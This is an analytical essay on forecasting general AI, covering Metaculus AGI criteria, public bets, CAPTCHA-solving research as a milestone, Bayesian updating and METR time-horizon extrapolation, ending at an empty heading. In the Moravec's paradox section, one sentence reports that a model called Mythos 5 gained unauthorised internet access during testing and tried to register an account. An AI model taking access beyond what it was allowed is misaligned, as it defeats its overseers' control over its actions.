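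A single system must do all four tasks and be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game. These requirements are meant to exclude four separate programs presented as one system.

AI systems have done most of these things separately. In a Winograd schema such as "The sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", the reader has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "wide" becomes "narrow". Google's ST-MoE model scored about 96% on a large set of these in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in March 2023, well above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016, though it received most of the questions as text. Montezuma's Revenge was a famously hard game for AI because the player can wander for a long time without scoring. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to look for unfamiliar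 situations in the game. After thousands of hours of play, it sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it couldn't answer exam questions.

The original wording allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, so that it can't memorise the answers. This was a sensible precaution in 2020, but companies now train their models on huge collections of internet text, which contain far more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish what is in them. A company would have to remove the exams and train a new model to show that it met this condition, and it would have little reason to spend the money. A model that does research mathematics might therefore fail the SAT requirement only because of what is in its training data.

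The 100-hour limit on Montezuma's Revenge is a better test, because learning quickly is part of what people mean by general ability. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models can work out an unfamiliar game. But those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge has rolling skulls that keep moving as the player decides what to do. When GPT-4 was the best model, a commenter in *Is weakly general AI already possible?* thought it would be amusing if a text-based system failed only because it couldn't play the game.

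*On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers the remaining task, the Turing test, the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can notice a weakness and keep asking about it. For example, GPT-4 was bad at most board games, and a judge could propose playing one by text. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but the judges were students and people recruited online, and they had five minutes. Metaculus's administrators have said that the Loebner condition requires reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine.

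The Loebner Prize has also ended, so nobody can win its silver medal. The organisers last held the contest in its traditional form in 2018 and ran it for the last time, without judges, in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) therefore had to resolve as ambiguous. The question about weakly general AI can still resolve because it requires only a test of the same type, but somebody has to organise one.

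The question is unresolved. Its median forecast on Metaculus was around 2051 in early 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier. By June 2025 the median was February 2027, and a year later it was June 2028. In the latest listing it is September 3, 2027. AI improved a great deal between June 2025 and June 2026, yet the median moved 16 months further into the future. It seems more likely that forecasters had begun to pay attention to the question's detailed criteria than that they had become more pessimistic about AI.

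### The stronger question

Barnett made the conditions for the "first general AI system" much harder. Each must be achievable by at least some humans, but not necessarily by a typical graduate. The Turing test lasts two hours, participants can send images and audio as well as text, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given the right robotic hardware and human-readable instructions. It must average at least 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, collected by Hendrycks and others, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with one attempt at each. Here too, a single system must pass all the tests.

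The average score on the exam questions was the first requirement that AI systems met. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% in December 2023 with many attempts at each question, and OpenAI's o1 did so with single attempts the next year. The condition on every subject is problematic because some of the official answers are wrong. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh checked a sample of the questions in 2024 and found errors in more than half of those on virology, so a system could know virology very well and still score less than 75%.

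The programming condition has become hard to check because it relies on APPS, a benchmark from 2021, and companies now mostly report results on newer ones. Current models write long programs, so they may well meet the condition, but a forecaster needs a published score to confirm it.

The model car is the only physical task in either list and is probably the main reason the two dates differ. It is a narrow test of what Barnett calls "general robotic capabilities". A company could spend a year training a robot to build this one Ferrari, and the robot would meet the condition even if it couldn't make a bed. An AI that could run a household but had never been given a model kit would not have met it, although Barnett's rules accept a "sufficiently similar" demonstration.

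Barnett seems to have expected problems of this kind, because his question can resolve in three ways: a direct demonstration of everything on the list, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the conditions, or a majority vote of a committee made up of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. The question then resolves to the date the system was first publicly described, even if the decision comes much later.

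The second route could have produced a result in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Brockman's statement didn't count because he didn't say that Astra could build the Ferrari, pass the two-hour test and reach both scores. Huang isn't one of Astra's developers, so his opinion wouldn't have counted even if he had said this.

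This question is also unresolved. Its median was February 2033 in June 2026 and is November 8, 2030 in Metaculus' latest listing, a little over three years after the median for weakly general AI. That order makes sense, since the stronger conditions should take longer to meet. The Turing test allows a more direct check, because it is one item on the stronger list and so should not have a later median than the full list. In October 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, while the median for the full list was in 2033. Forecasters evidently expected the other items to add several years.

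Some people think even the stronger list is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small prediction market where people bet play money. Its author worries that a rigid system that can't develop new skills could meet every condition. Traders see a 76% chance that the author won't feel comfortable calling the system that meets them AGI.

### Bets on tests and lists

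People who bet on AI have to write resolution criteria that both sides will accept, and they have tried both a single test and a list of tasks. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges each talk by text to the machine and to three people, for two hours per conversation. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine has to do at least as well as two of the three people.

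The judges in this test can ask about anything that fits into a text conversation, so the milestone is broader than it looks. A good judge will look for whatever the machine does worst. The test therefore works like a very long list of tasks, where the result depends on the one the machine is least likely to manage, which makes it hard for AI with uneven abilities. If the judges could send photos, one question about the mugs in a photo might have been enough to expose a model that could prove theorems.

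To pass the test, a machine must also pretend to be slower and more ignorant than it is, which has little to do with intelligence. For example, it would give itself away by instantly multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Kapor could win the bet because a company had built a brilliant system but hadn't taught it to impersonate a person. Still, many people treat the test as a good substitute for AGI. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with either Barnett's rules or those of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet as the suggested rules. When that market opened, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil about an 88% chance of winning.

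Gary Marcus prefers lists. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not do more than two of the following five things by the end of 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

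Musk didn't take the bet. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a new bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list keeps most of the 2022 tasks, drops the cooking task and adds some very hard ones, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to expect to come out ahead, though people also bet for publicity or to make a point.

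Neither of Marcus's lists requires AI to do every task, which makes AI more likely to win. If AI has an 80% chance of doing each of ten independent tasks, it has an 11% chance of doing all ten but a 68% chance of doing at least eight. This also prevents one badly worded task from deciding the bet. However, AI can win while failing completely at something important. In the 2022 bet, a system with no body could have won by completing the film, novel and coding tasks. Marcus accepted this, though he had chosen the cooking task because kitchens differ from each other and software doesn't help much with physical work such as handling hot pans.

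The bets also differ in whether a single system must do everything. Kurzweil needs one machine that can handle whatever the judges think of, while Brundage could win with a different specialized AI for each task. Full automation of labor could likewise arrive with a different machine for each job.

### Awkward lists and vague questions

Critics of these lists usually point out that the last task sets the date, so one strange condition can delay the whole list for years. Examples include the limit on SAT exams and the faulty virology answers. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet no, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule. The bet was sensible, but we can infer little from it about how capable the trader expected AI to be.

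Defenders of lists reply, with some reason, that a vague question never resolves at all. The same market was to resolve as YES if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and another trader refused to bet on those terms because the experts would be biased. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog similarly objected to the project's definition of AGI, which requires AI to match top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". Without a rule for "virtually", two people betting against each other could look at the same system in 2030 and both believe they had won.

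Precise questions can also fail to resolve, which weakens the reply. The question about the Loebner medal had a clear condition until the contest ended. A vague question can resolve if someone has the job of deciding, as the expert panel does. Barnett's rules combine a list that anyone can check with a committee that decides if the list can't settle the question.

The critics are right, though, on the more basic point that the latest-task argument works only for tasks that are part of general ability. General ability can't arrive before any task it includes, so a low probability for one of those tasks is a good reason for a low probability of general ability. Learning a new game in 100 hours is plausibly part of general ability, but having seen fewer than ten SAT exams is not, since a generally able system could have seen thousands. A condition like that can make the date for the list later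 than the date for general ability, in which case a late forecast for the list isn't evidence that general ability will arrive late.

A list's date can also be too early, because lists leave out some of what general ability requires. Metaculus's weaker list doesn't require a system to remember last week's work or notice that its instructions make no sense. A company could train one model on exam problems, Winograd schemas and Atari games until it met those three conditions, and the model might be no better than before at anything else. Publishing a list makes this more likely, because developers then know exactly what to train for. The date can therefore be too early or too late, and the headline median doesn't show which error is larger.

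It would help if question writers allowed a few failures, as Marcus did, while still requiring the tasks they consider essential. Forecasting sites could also publish a date for each condition as well as for the whole list. Readers would then know whether September 2027 is a forecast of when machines will withstand questioning by a determined judge, or of when someone will choose to train a model without the SAT exams.

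## CAPTCHA solving as a narrow milestone

One difficult task can delay a milestone that requires a whole list of them, so it helps to look at a single task with a long record. Website owners have used CAPTCHAs for more than twenty years. Researchers have defined them formally, measured how often programs pass them and compared the results with people's scores. This record makes CAPTCHAs a good case for working out how much one narrow milestone should change a forecast about general ability.

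### An unsolved problem as a lock

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the theory behind it in *CAPTCHA* (2003). They wanted to protect websites with problems that AI researchers didn't know how to solve, much as cryptographers protect messages with arithmetic that nobody knows how to do quickly, such as factoring a very large number. Yahoo was already using one of their designs, in which people had to read a distorted word, to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts. The researchers called this a "win-win situation" because either the test would keep programs out or someone would solve a useful problem in AI.

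Von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people can pass and a computer can produce and mark. Anyone with a program that passes often enough must also be able to use it to solve a "hard" AI problem, meaning one that no current program could solve and that AI researchers agreed was hard. They couldn't prove that no program would ever pass, because they regarded the human brain as a program that does. The security of a CAPTCHA therefore depended on expert opinion at the time, and they noted that many of those experts expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

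One of their designs shows how the proof works. The user sees two pictures, the second of them distorted, and says whether they come from the same original. The rounds continue until the user recognises a matching pair or makes a mistake. Now suppose that a program is good at this, and that someone wants to know which of $N$ pictures a distorted image came from. They can run the program on the image paired with each of the $N$ pictures, keep the ones it labels as matches and pick one of those at random. If the program passes the test with probability $\eta$, the chance of picking the right picture is at least

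$$\frac{\eta}{1 + 2N(1-\eta)}.$$

With 1,000 pictures, a program that passes 99.9% of the time gives at least a one-in-three chance of finding the original. If it passes 99% of the time, the guaranteed minimum chance drops to about 5%.

The proof connects the test to the specific problem of undoing known distortions on a known set of pictures, not to intelligence in general. Von Ahn and colleagues didn't claim otherwise, but others have linked the test to intelligence more broadly. Future Timeline's *AI hits 100% accuracy with CAPTCHA, beating humans* (2024) quotes a study that places CAPTCHAs at the "exact boundary" between the cleverest machine and the least clever person. That description makes sense only if people and machines belong on a single scale, with every machine below every person until a machine overtakes the least clever person.

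Yahoo's test lacked even the narrower kind of proof. In 2002 the computer scientists Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed it about 80% of the time. They considered the program a real advance in reading text. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it but warned that a test without a proof might have weaknesses of its own that a program could exploit without being much good at reading anything else.

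### Special-purpose programs

In December 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google published a neural network they had built to read house numbers in Street View photographs. It also read the hardest distorted text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own CAPTCHA service, with 99.8% accuracy. This is close to the "win-win" that von Ahn and colleagues had hoped for, because reading house numbers helps Google put addresses on its maps. The network could read only numbers and short strings of letters.

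Four years later the company Vicarious reported in *Science* that its program had solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's distorted texts, compared with about 87% for people. The program scored lower than Google's network, but it had learned from a few clean examples of each letter, whereas Google's network had needed millions of labelled images. People also get used to a new typeface after seeing a few letters, so Vicarious's result is arguably better evidence of humanlike learning.

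*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), by Andrew Searles and colleagues, measured how quickly and accurately 1,400 people solved 14,000 puzzles of the kinds found on popular websites. With distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the version. Published programs took less than a second and were right up to 99.8% of the time. With Google's image grids, accuracy was closer, at 81% for people and 85% for programs.

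Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that repeating a test widens any gap between people and programs. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. By 2023, repetition favored programs. Someone who reads 84% of distorted words correctly has a 42% chance of getting five in a row right, while a program that reads 99.8% correctly has a 99% chance.

In 2024, Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that their image-recognition program solved 100% of the puzzles in reCAPTCHA v2, the version with grids of traffic lights and buses. Earlier studies had reached 68% to 71%. According to Future Timeline, the program needed about as many challenges as human users to get through, so the 100% seems to mean that it always passed eventually, not that it identified every image correctly on the first attempt.

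### General-purpose models

From 2025, researchers increasingly tested general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, on CAPTCHAs by giving them control of a web browser. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) covered 20 modern kinds of puzzle and left out distorted text and simple image grids as too easy. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 40%.

Later that year, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported results for three models on reCAPTCHA v2, which the ETH program had beaten the year before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. There were only 75 trials, apparently 25 for each model, so the difference between the first two is a single trial. GPT-5 often ran out of time because it reasoned for too long. All three models almost always failed when one object was spread over several squares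 of the grid, a version the testers found easier than the others. Roundtable sells a rival method of recognising humans, so it benefits if CAPTCHAs look weak, though higher scores would have made them look weaker.

Two studies from December 2025 tested models on a wider range of puzzles. *COGNITION* (2025) tested seven models on 18 puzzle types in real use. The models reliably solved puzzles that mostly required recognising things, at about human speed and cost. They had much more trouble with puzzles that required finding an exact position or reasoning about space in several steps. When the researchers redesigned puzzles to rely more on these skills, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%. *CAPTURE* (2025) tested 11 models on puzzles from 31 vendors and found that the models were still less accurate than people.

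The most detailed recent results come from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. On an older puzzle in which the user picks out a named animal, the leading models of early 2026 scored 100%. On "Bingo", in which the user swaps two pictures to complete a line, they scored 80% to 90%. The team then designed 27 new types of puzzle, with tasks such as following a moving shape, counting holes or dragging jigsaw pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of these, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Its score on each type is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it tried five puzzles of each type and solved eight of the 135.

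When Liu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer, its score rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%. In one typical failure, a model looked at the right part of a jigsaw but pressed "Submit" without moving anything.

The team chose puzzles that were hard for AI, keeping a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90% of a small sample. The 5.9% therefore doesn't measure how often models fail at things people find easy, but it does show that in early 2026 designers could still find 27 types of puzzle that were easy for people and hard for AI.

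Newer models may well do better, but the reports about them conflict. *« I'm Not a Robot »* (Lausson, 2026) reports an OpenAI engineer's statement that GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. In the same month, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a description of a Claude model that was looking for the odd shape out and went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired. Schneier, a security specialist, found it "hard to know what to believe".

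Both reports could be true, since the two models faced different puzzles. The game is also a poor CAPTCHA by the 2003 definition, which requires that most people can pass. One of Schneier's readers, who had spent years in biology, couldn't get past level 4, where players must pick out the vegetables. GPT-6 Astra's score on the 27 types designed by Liu and colleagues would be much more useful than either report.

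### Why there is no single date

Someone who had asked in 2002 when AI would solve CAPTCHAs could have received any of these answers:

| What has to happen | When |
|---|---|
| A program reads most of Yahoo's distorted words | 2002 |
| A program reads reCAPTCHA's hardest text almost perfectly | 2013 |
| A program always gets through Google's image grids | 2024 |
| A general-purpose model usually gets through Google's image grids | 2025 |
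| A general-purpose model matches people on new puzzles designed to defeat it | No published case |

The table covers 24 years, and the last row is still open. One reason is that website owners replace a CAPTCHA once programs can pass it, so the puzzles in use at any time are mostly ones that programs can't yet pass reliably. The answer to "Can AI solve today's CAPTCHAs?" could have been "not really" in most years since 2003, even though programs passed one kind of puzzle after another. Von Ahn and colleagues expected CAPTCHAs to be replaced this way and considered it an advantage over encryption, because a CAPTCHA only has to work for the minute someone spends answering it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades.

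Special-purpose and general systems also pass at different times. Plesner and colleagues' program solved every Google image grid it was tested on in 2024, but a year later three of the best general-purpose models failed between 40% and 72% of the time. A forecaster who wrote only "AI" in the question would have to accept the earlier date, although the later one is better evidence of general ability.

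When a CAPTCHA counts as solved also depends on the success rate required. Security researchers have often regarded a CAPTCHA as broken once a program passes 1% of the time, because the program can keep trying. Vicarious's program far exceeded that standard but was still well below human accuracy. A website owner and a forecaster of human-level AI could therefore give dates many years apart for when the same test was solved.

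In many modern CAPTCHAs, the puzzle is only part of the test. According to course notes from Rutgers University, reCAPTCHA first looks at a visitor's behaviour, including mouse movements, and may show a puzzle only if that leaves doubt. Its third version has no puzzle and gives each visitor a risk score, so "solving" it has no clear meaning. A program could get a good score without any skill at recognising images, and a person with unusual browsing habits could get a bad one. Google has also begun testing a check that depends more on having a hand than on any mental ability, because visitors wave or make other gestures at their webcam (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human*).

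Few dated forecasts can be compared with this record. Von Ahn and colleagues gave no year, and the AI Impacts surveys didn't ask about CAPTCHAs. The designers of each new generation of CAPTCHAs made a kind of forecast, because they expected programs to be unable to solve their puzzles for a useful time. Liu and colleagues describe how designers moved from distorted text to photographs because they assumed that machines couldn't recognise objects in varied scenes, then to game-like puzzles when that assumption failed. But without dates, nobody can tell whether programs solved the puzzles sooner or later than the designers expected.

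### How much one milestone should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what a milestone is worth as evidence. Let $H$ mean that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which does every task better and more cheaply than people, will arrive within ten years. Let $S$ mean that AI solves CAPTCHAs. Then

$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S \mid H)\,P(H) + P(S \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

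Suppose a forecaster gives $H$ a 10% chance. She thinks AI is 99% likely to solve CAPTCHAs if HLMI is that close, and 90% likely to solve them otherwise, since someone can always write a program for one kind of puzzle. When AI does solve them, her new probability is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.90 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.099}{0.909} \approx 10.9\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them much. The formula measures the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the two likelihoods, here $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$, and doesn't include how hard the task is for people. If she had given CAPTCHAs only a 60% chance of being solved without HLMI on the way, the ratio would be 1.65 and her belief would rise to about 15%.

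Once the first few CAPTCHAs have been solved, solving another adds little evidence, because the same improvements in image recognition defeated many of these puzzles. The next success is likely under either hypothesis, so its ratio is close to 1. If ten CAPTCHAs instead each gave an independent ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, which would raise a probability of 10% to 22%.

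If AI had been unable to solve CAPTCHAs, that would have changed the forecast more. The ratio would have been $0.01/0.10$, and the forecaster's 10% would have dropped to about 1%. The size of the drop depends heavily on how sure she was in the first place. With 95% in place of 99%, her forecast would have fallen only to about 5%.

ARC Prize applies a similar principle to the present, holding that AGI has not arrived as long as people can solve tasks that AI cannot. One clear failure at something every adult can do is nearly decisive evidence that AGI does not exist today, but it is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, since developers may fix the problem in the next model. GPT-5.2's 5.9% on the new puzzles is therefore strong evidence that it was not an AGI in early 2026, but only a weak reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

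### Problems that only a general system could solve

The forecaster should raise her estimate much more when AI does something that a narrow system almost certainly couldn't do. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of being reached if HLMI is within ten years and only a 6% chance otherwise. The ratio is 10, so reaching the milestone would raise her probability of HLMI within ten years from 10% to about 53%. AI is less likely to reach this milestone than to solve CAPTCHAs in either case, but it is especially unlikely to do so if HLMI is further away.

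Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require solving all the central problems of AI, so that a machine able to solve it could do everything else as well. The term, usually credited to the researcher Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s, is an analogy with "NP-complete" problems in mathematics. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would provide a fast method for thousands of others, because mathematicians have proved that they can translate the others into it.

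Nobody has a proof like that for AI. Von Ahn and colleagues showed how to convert one problem, matching distorted pictures, into a test. To prove that a test was AI-complete, someone would have to convert every problem that people can solve with their minds into it. Without that proof, researchers who call a problem AI-complete mostly mean that they can't think of a shortcut, and they have been wrong before. They often called translation AI-complete, arguing that a translator has to understand what the text is about. But machine translation became good enough for everyday use years before any program could plan a holiday or write working software.

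The Turing test is a better test of general intelligence than a CAPTCHA, since a well-informed judge can ask about almost anything, while a CAPTCHA is judged by a simple program. A computer also has to produce and mark a CAPTCHA without having the ability that the CAPTCHA is supposed to detect. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted to test whether users understood text, but a website would have needed a program that could write sensible paragraphs, and such a program could probably also recognise them. Designers have relied on images for so long because distorting a picture is much easier than recognising what is in it. Few problems are so much easier to create than to solve, and those that are tend to be narrow.

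### Moravec's paradox

CAPTCHA designers also rely on a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. He argued that people don't notice how difficult seeing and moving are because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning, in his view, evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

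A Claude model got stuck on a CAPTCHA when it tried to register for an account on an index of Python software. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5, which had gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing.

The paradox may help explain why AI's abilities are so uneven, but the history of CAPTCHAs fits it only in part. Reading smudged letters and spotting buses are tasks of perception, and programs mastered them in 2013 and 2024, when AI was still of little use in research mathematics. Both tasks involve a still picture, a short answer and a huge supply of labelled examples. Movement, or an action the user must perform precisely, is more common in the puzzles that GPT-5.2 failed to solve. Whether a task is easy or hard for machines seems to depend at least as much on the available training data as on how long ago the skill evolved.

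CAPTCHAs are also subject to a selection effect, because they are useful only if people pass them and programs fail. Designers therefore keep only the tasks that fit the paradox, and Liu and colleagues made this selection an explicit step in their method. A large collection of CAPTCHAs that AI fails shows that such tasks exist, but not that tasks people find easy are usually hard for machines.

### A harder test to prepare for

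ARC-AGI-3 is closer than any CAPTCHA to a test that only a general system could pass, because a developer can't write a program for each unfamiliar game beforehand. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which implies that some did not. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* therefore overstated human performance when it reported that every human tester solved every game at the first attempt.

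Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. Like the designers' expectations about CAPTCHAs, this was an undated forecast about where machines would fall short. It failed within six months, when GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features switched on, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

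Suppose the forecaster had thought such a result twice as likely if HLMI was within ten years as if it was not. Her 10% estimate would rise to about 18%, a much bigger change than the one from CAPTCHAs. She might reasonably choose a smaller ratio, since a system could be excellent at learning such games and still be many years away from plumbing or nursing. To justify a ratio of 10, she would need a reason to think that a system without those wider abilities would almost always fail at such games.

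## Extrapolating from benchmarks to general ability

One test result usually moves a forecast by a few percentage points. Some forecasters learn more from tests by tracking a single measure across many AI models, fitting a trend and extending it to the level they think general ability requires. This method requires a measure that keeps rising, a growth rate and a target. The target is the hardest to set because nobody has ever tested a generally able AI.

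### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a given success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They get the same instructions as the AI and try to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that three people complete in 1, 2 and 4 hours is a 2-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

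The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls smoothly from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with $h = 8$ hours and $k = 1$. The formula gives it a 50% chance on 8-hour tasks, 80% on 2-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

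At task lengths near its 50% horizon, a model may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR instead looks for work like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

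### From a time horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the date on which it reaches a target is

$$\text{date} = \text{today} + d \times \log_2\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current horizon}}.$$

METR published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

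Suppose the current 50% horizon is a working week of 40 hours and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours. The target is 50 times as long, so reaching it takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 20 months, which gives a date of July 2028.

The July 2028 date depends more on the growth rate than on the exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that systematic errors in human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10% in the reanalysis. But the trend has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If growth returned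 to the 210-day pace, AI would not be able to do year-long tasks until about March 2030.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. In March, METR (2026) had reported that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. The new task set should help, but hiring people to spend weeks on one task is expensive, so METR can afford to test the fewest people on the longest tasks.

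A tenfold increase in human time may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the historical growth in horizons came from crossing this easy stretch, which is a reason to give the early part of the trend less weight. It is unknown whether there are more flat stretches, or steep ones, among tasks that take months.

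Extrapolation can estimate when the horizon will reach a year, but the choice of a year as the target needs a separate argument. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered his target for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up its software engineers. He cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. At the current rate of horizon growth, this change moves his forecast almost six months earlier.

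The forum post *METR Time Horizons* projects horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would let AI companies do their research about twice as fast, with broadly human-level AI soon afterwards. The arithmetic is fine, but the post's link between a six-month horizon and doubled research speed is a guess. METR itself estimates, as described below, that one company's progress had nearly doubled in speed by the autumn of 2026, when horizons were about a week.

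### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed published model that starts from trends like these and ends at superintelligence. It goes through four stages:

1. Automated Coder (AC)
2. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI
3. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
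4. superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at those tasks

The model tracks "effective compute", meaning the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The modellers choose how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the model simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that amount. Growth in effective compute speeds up further growth, because AI that writes code speeds up the research that produces better algorithms.

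Once AI does all the coding, progress depends heavily on research taste, which is skill at choosing the experiments worth running. This part of the model depends most on how quickly AI's taste improves. Kokotajlo set this rate at 3.0 and his colleague Eli Lifland at 2.1. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland wrote that using his estimate in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. No one has measured the rate well. Lifland raised his estimate to 2.3 in August after seeing unpublished results from a company that tests research taste.

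Until August 2026, the model's forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was based on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that this approach had "huge weaknesses". They couldn't say which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer changes the date a lot. The team kept the time horizon method and added two others, based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. All three authors prefer to extrapolate coding uplift.

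### Working out a date from coding uplift

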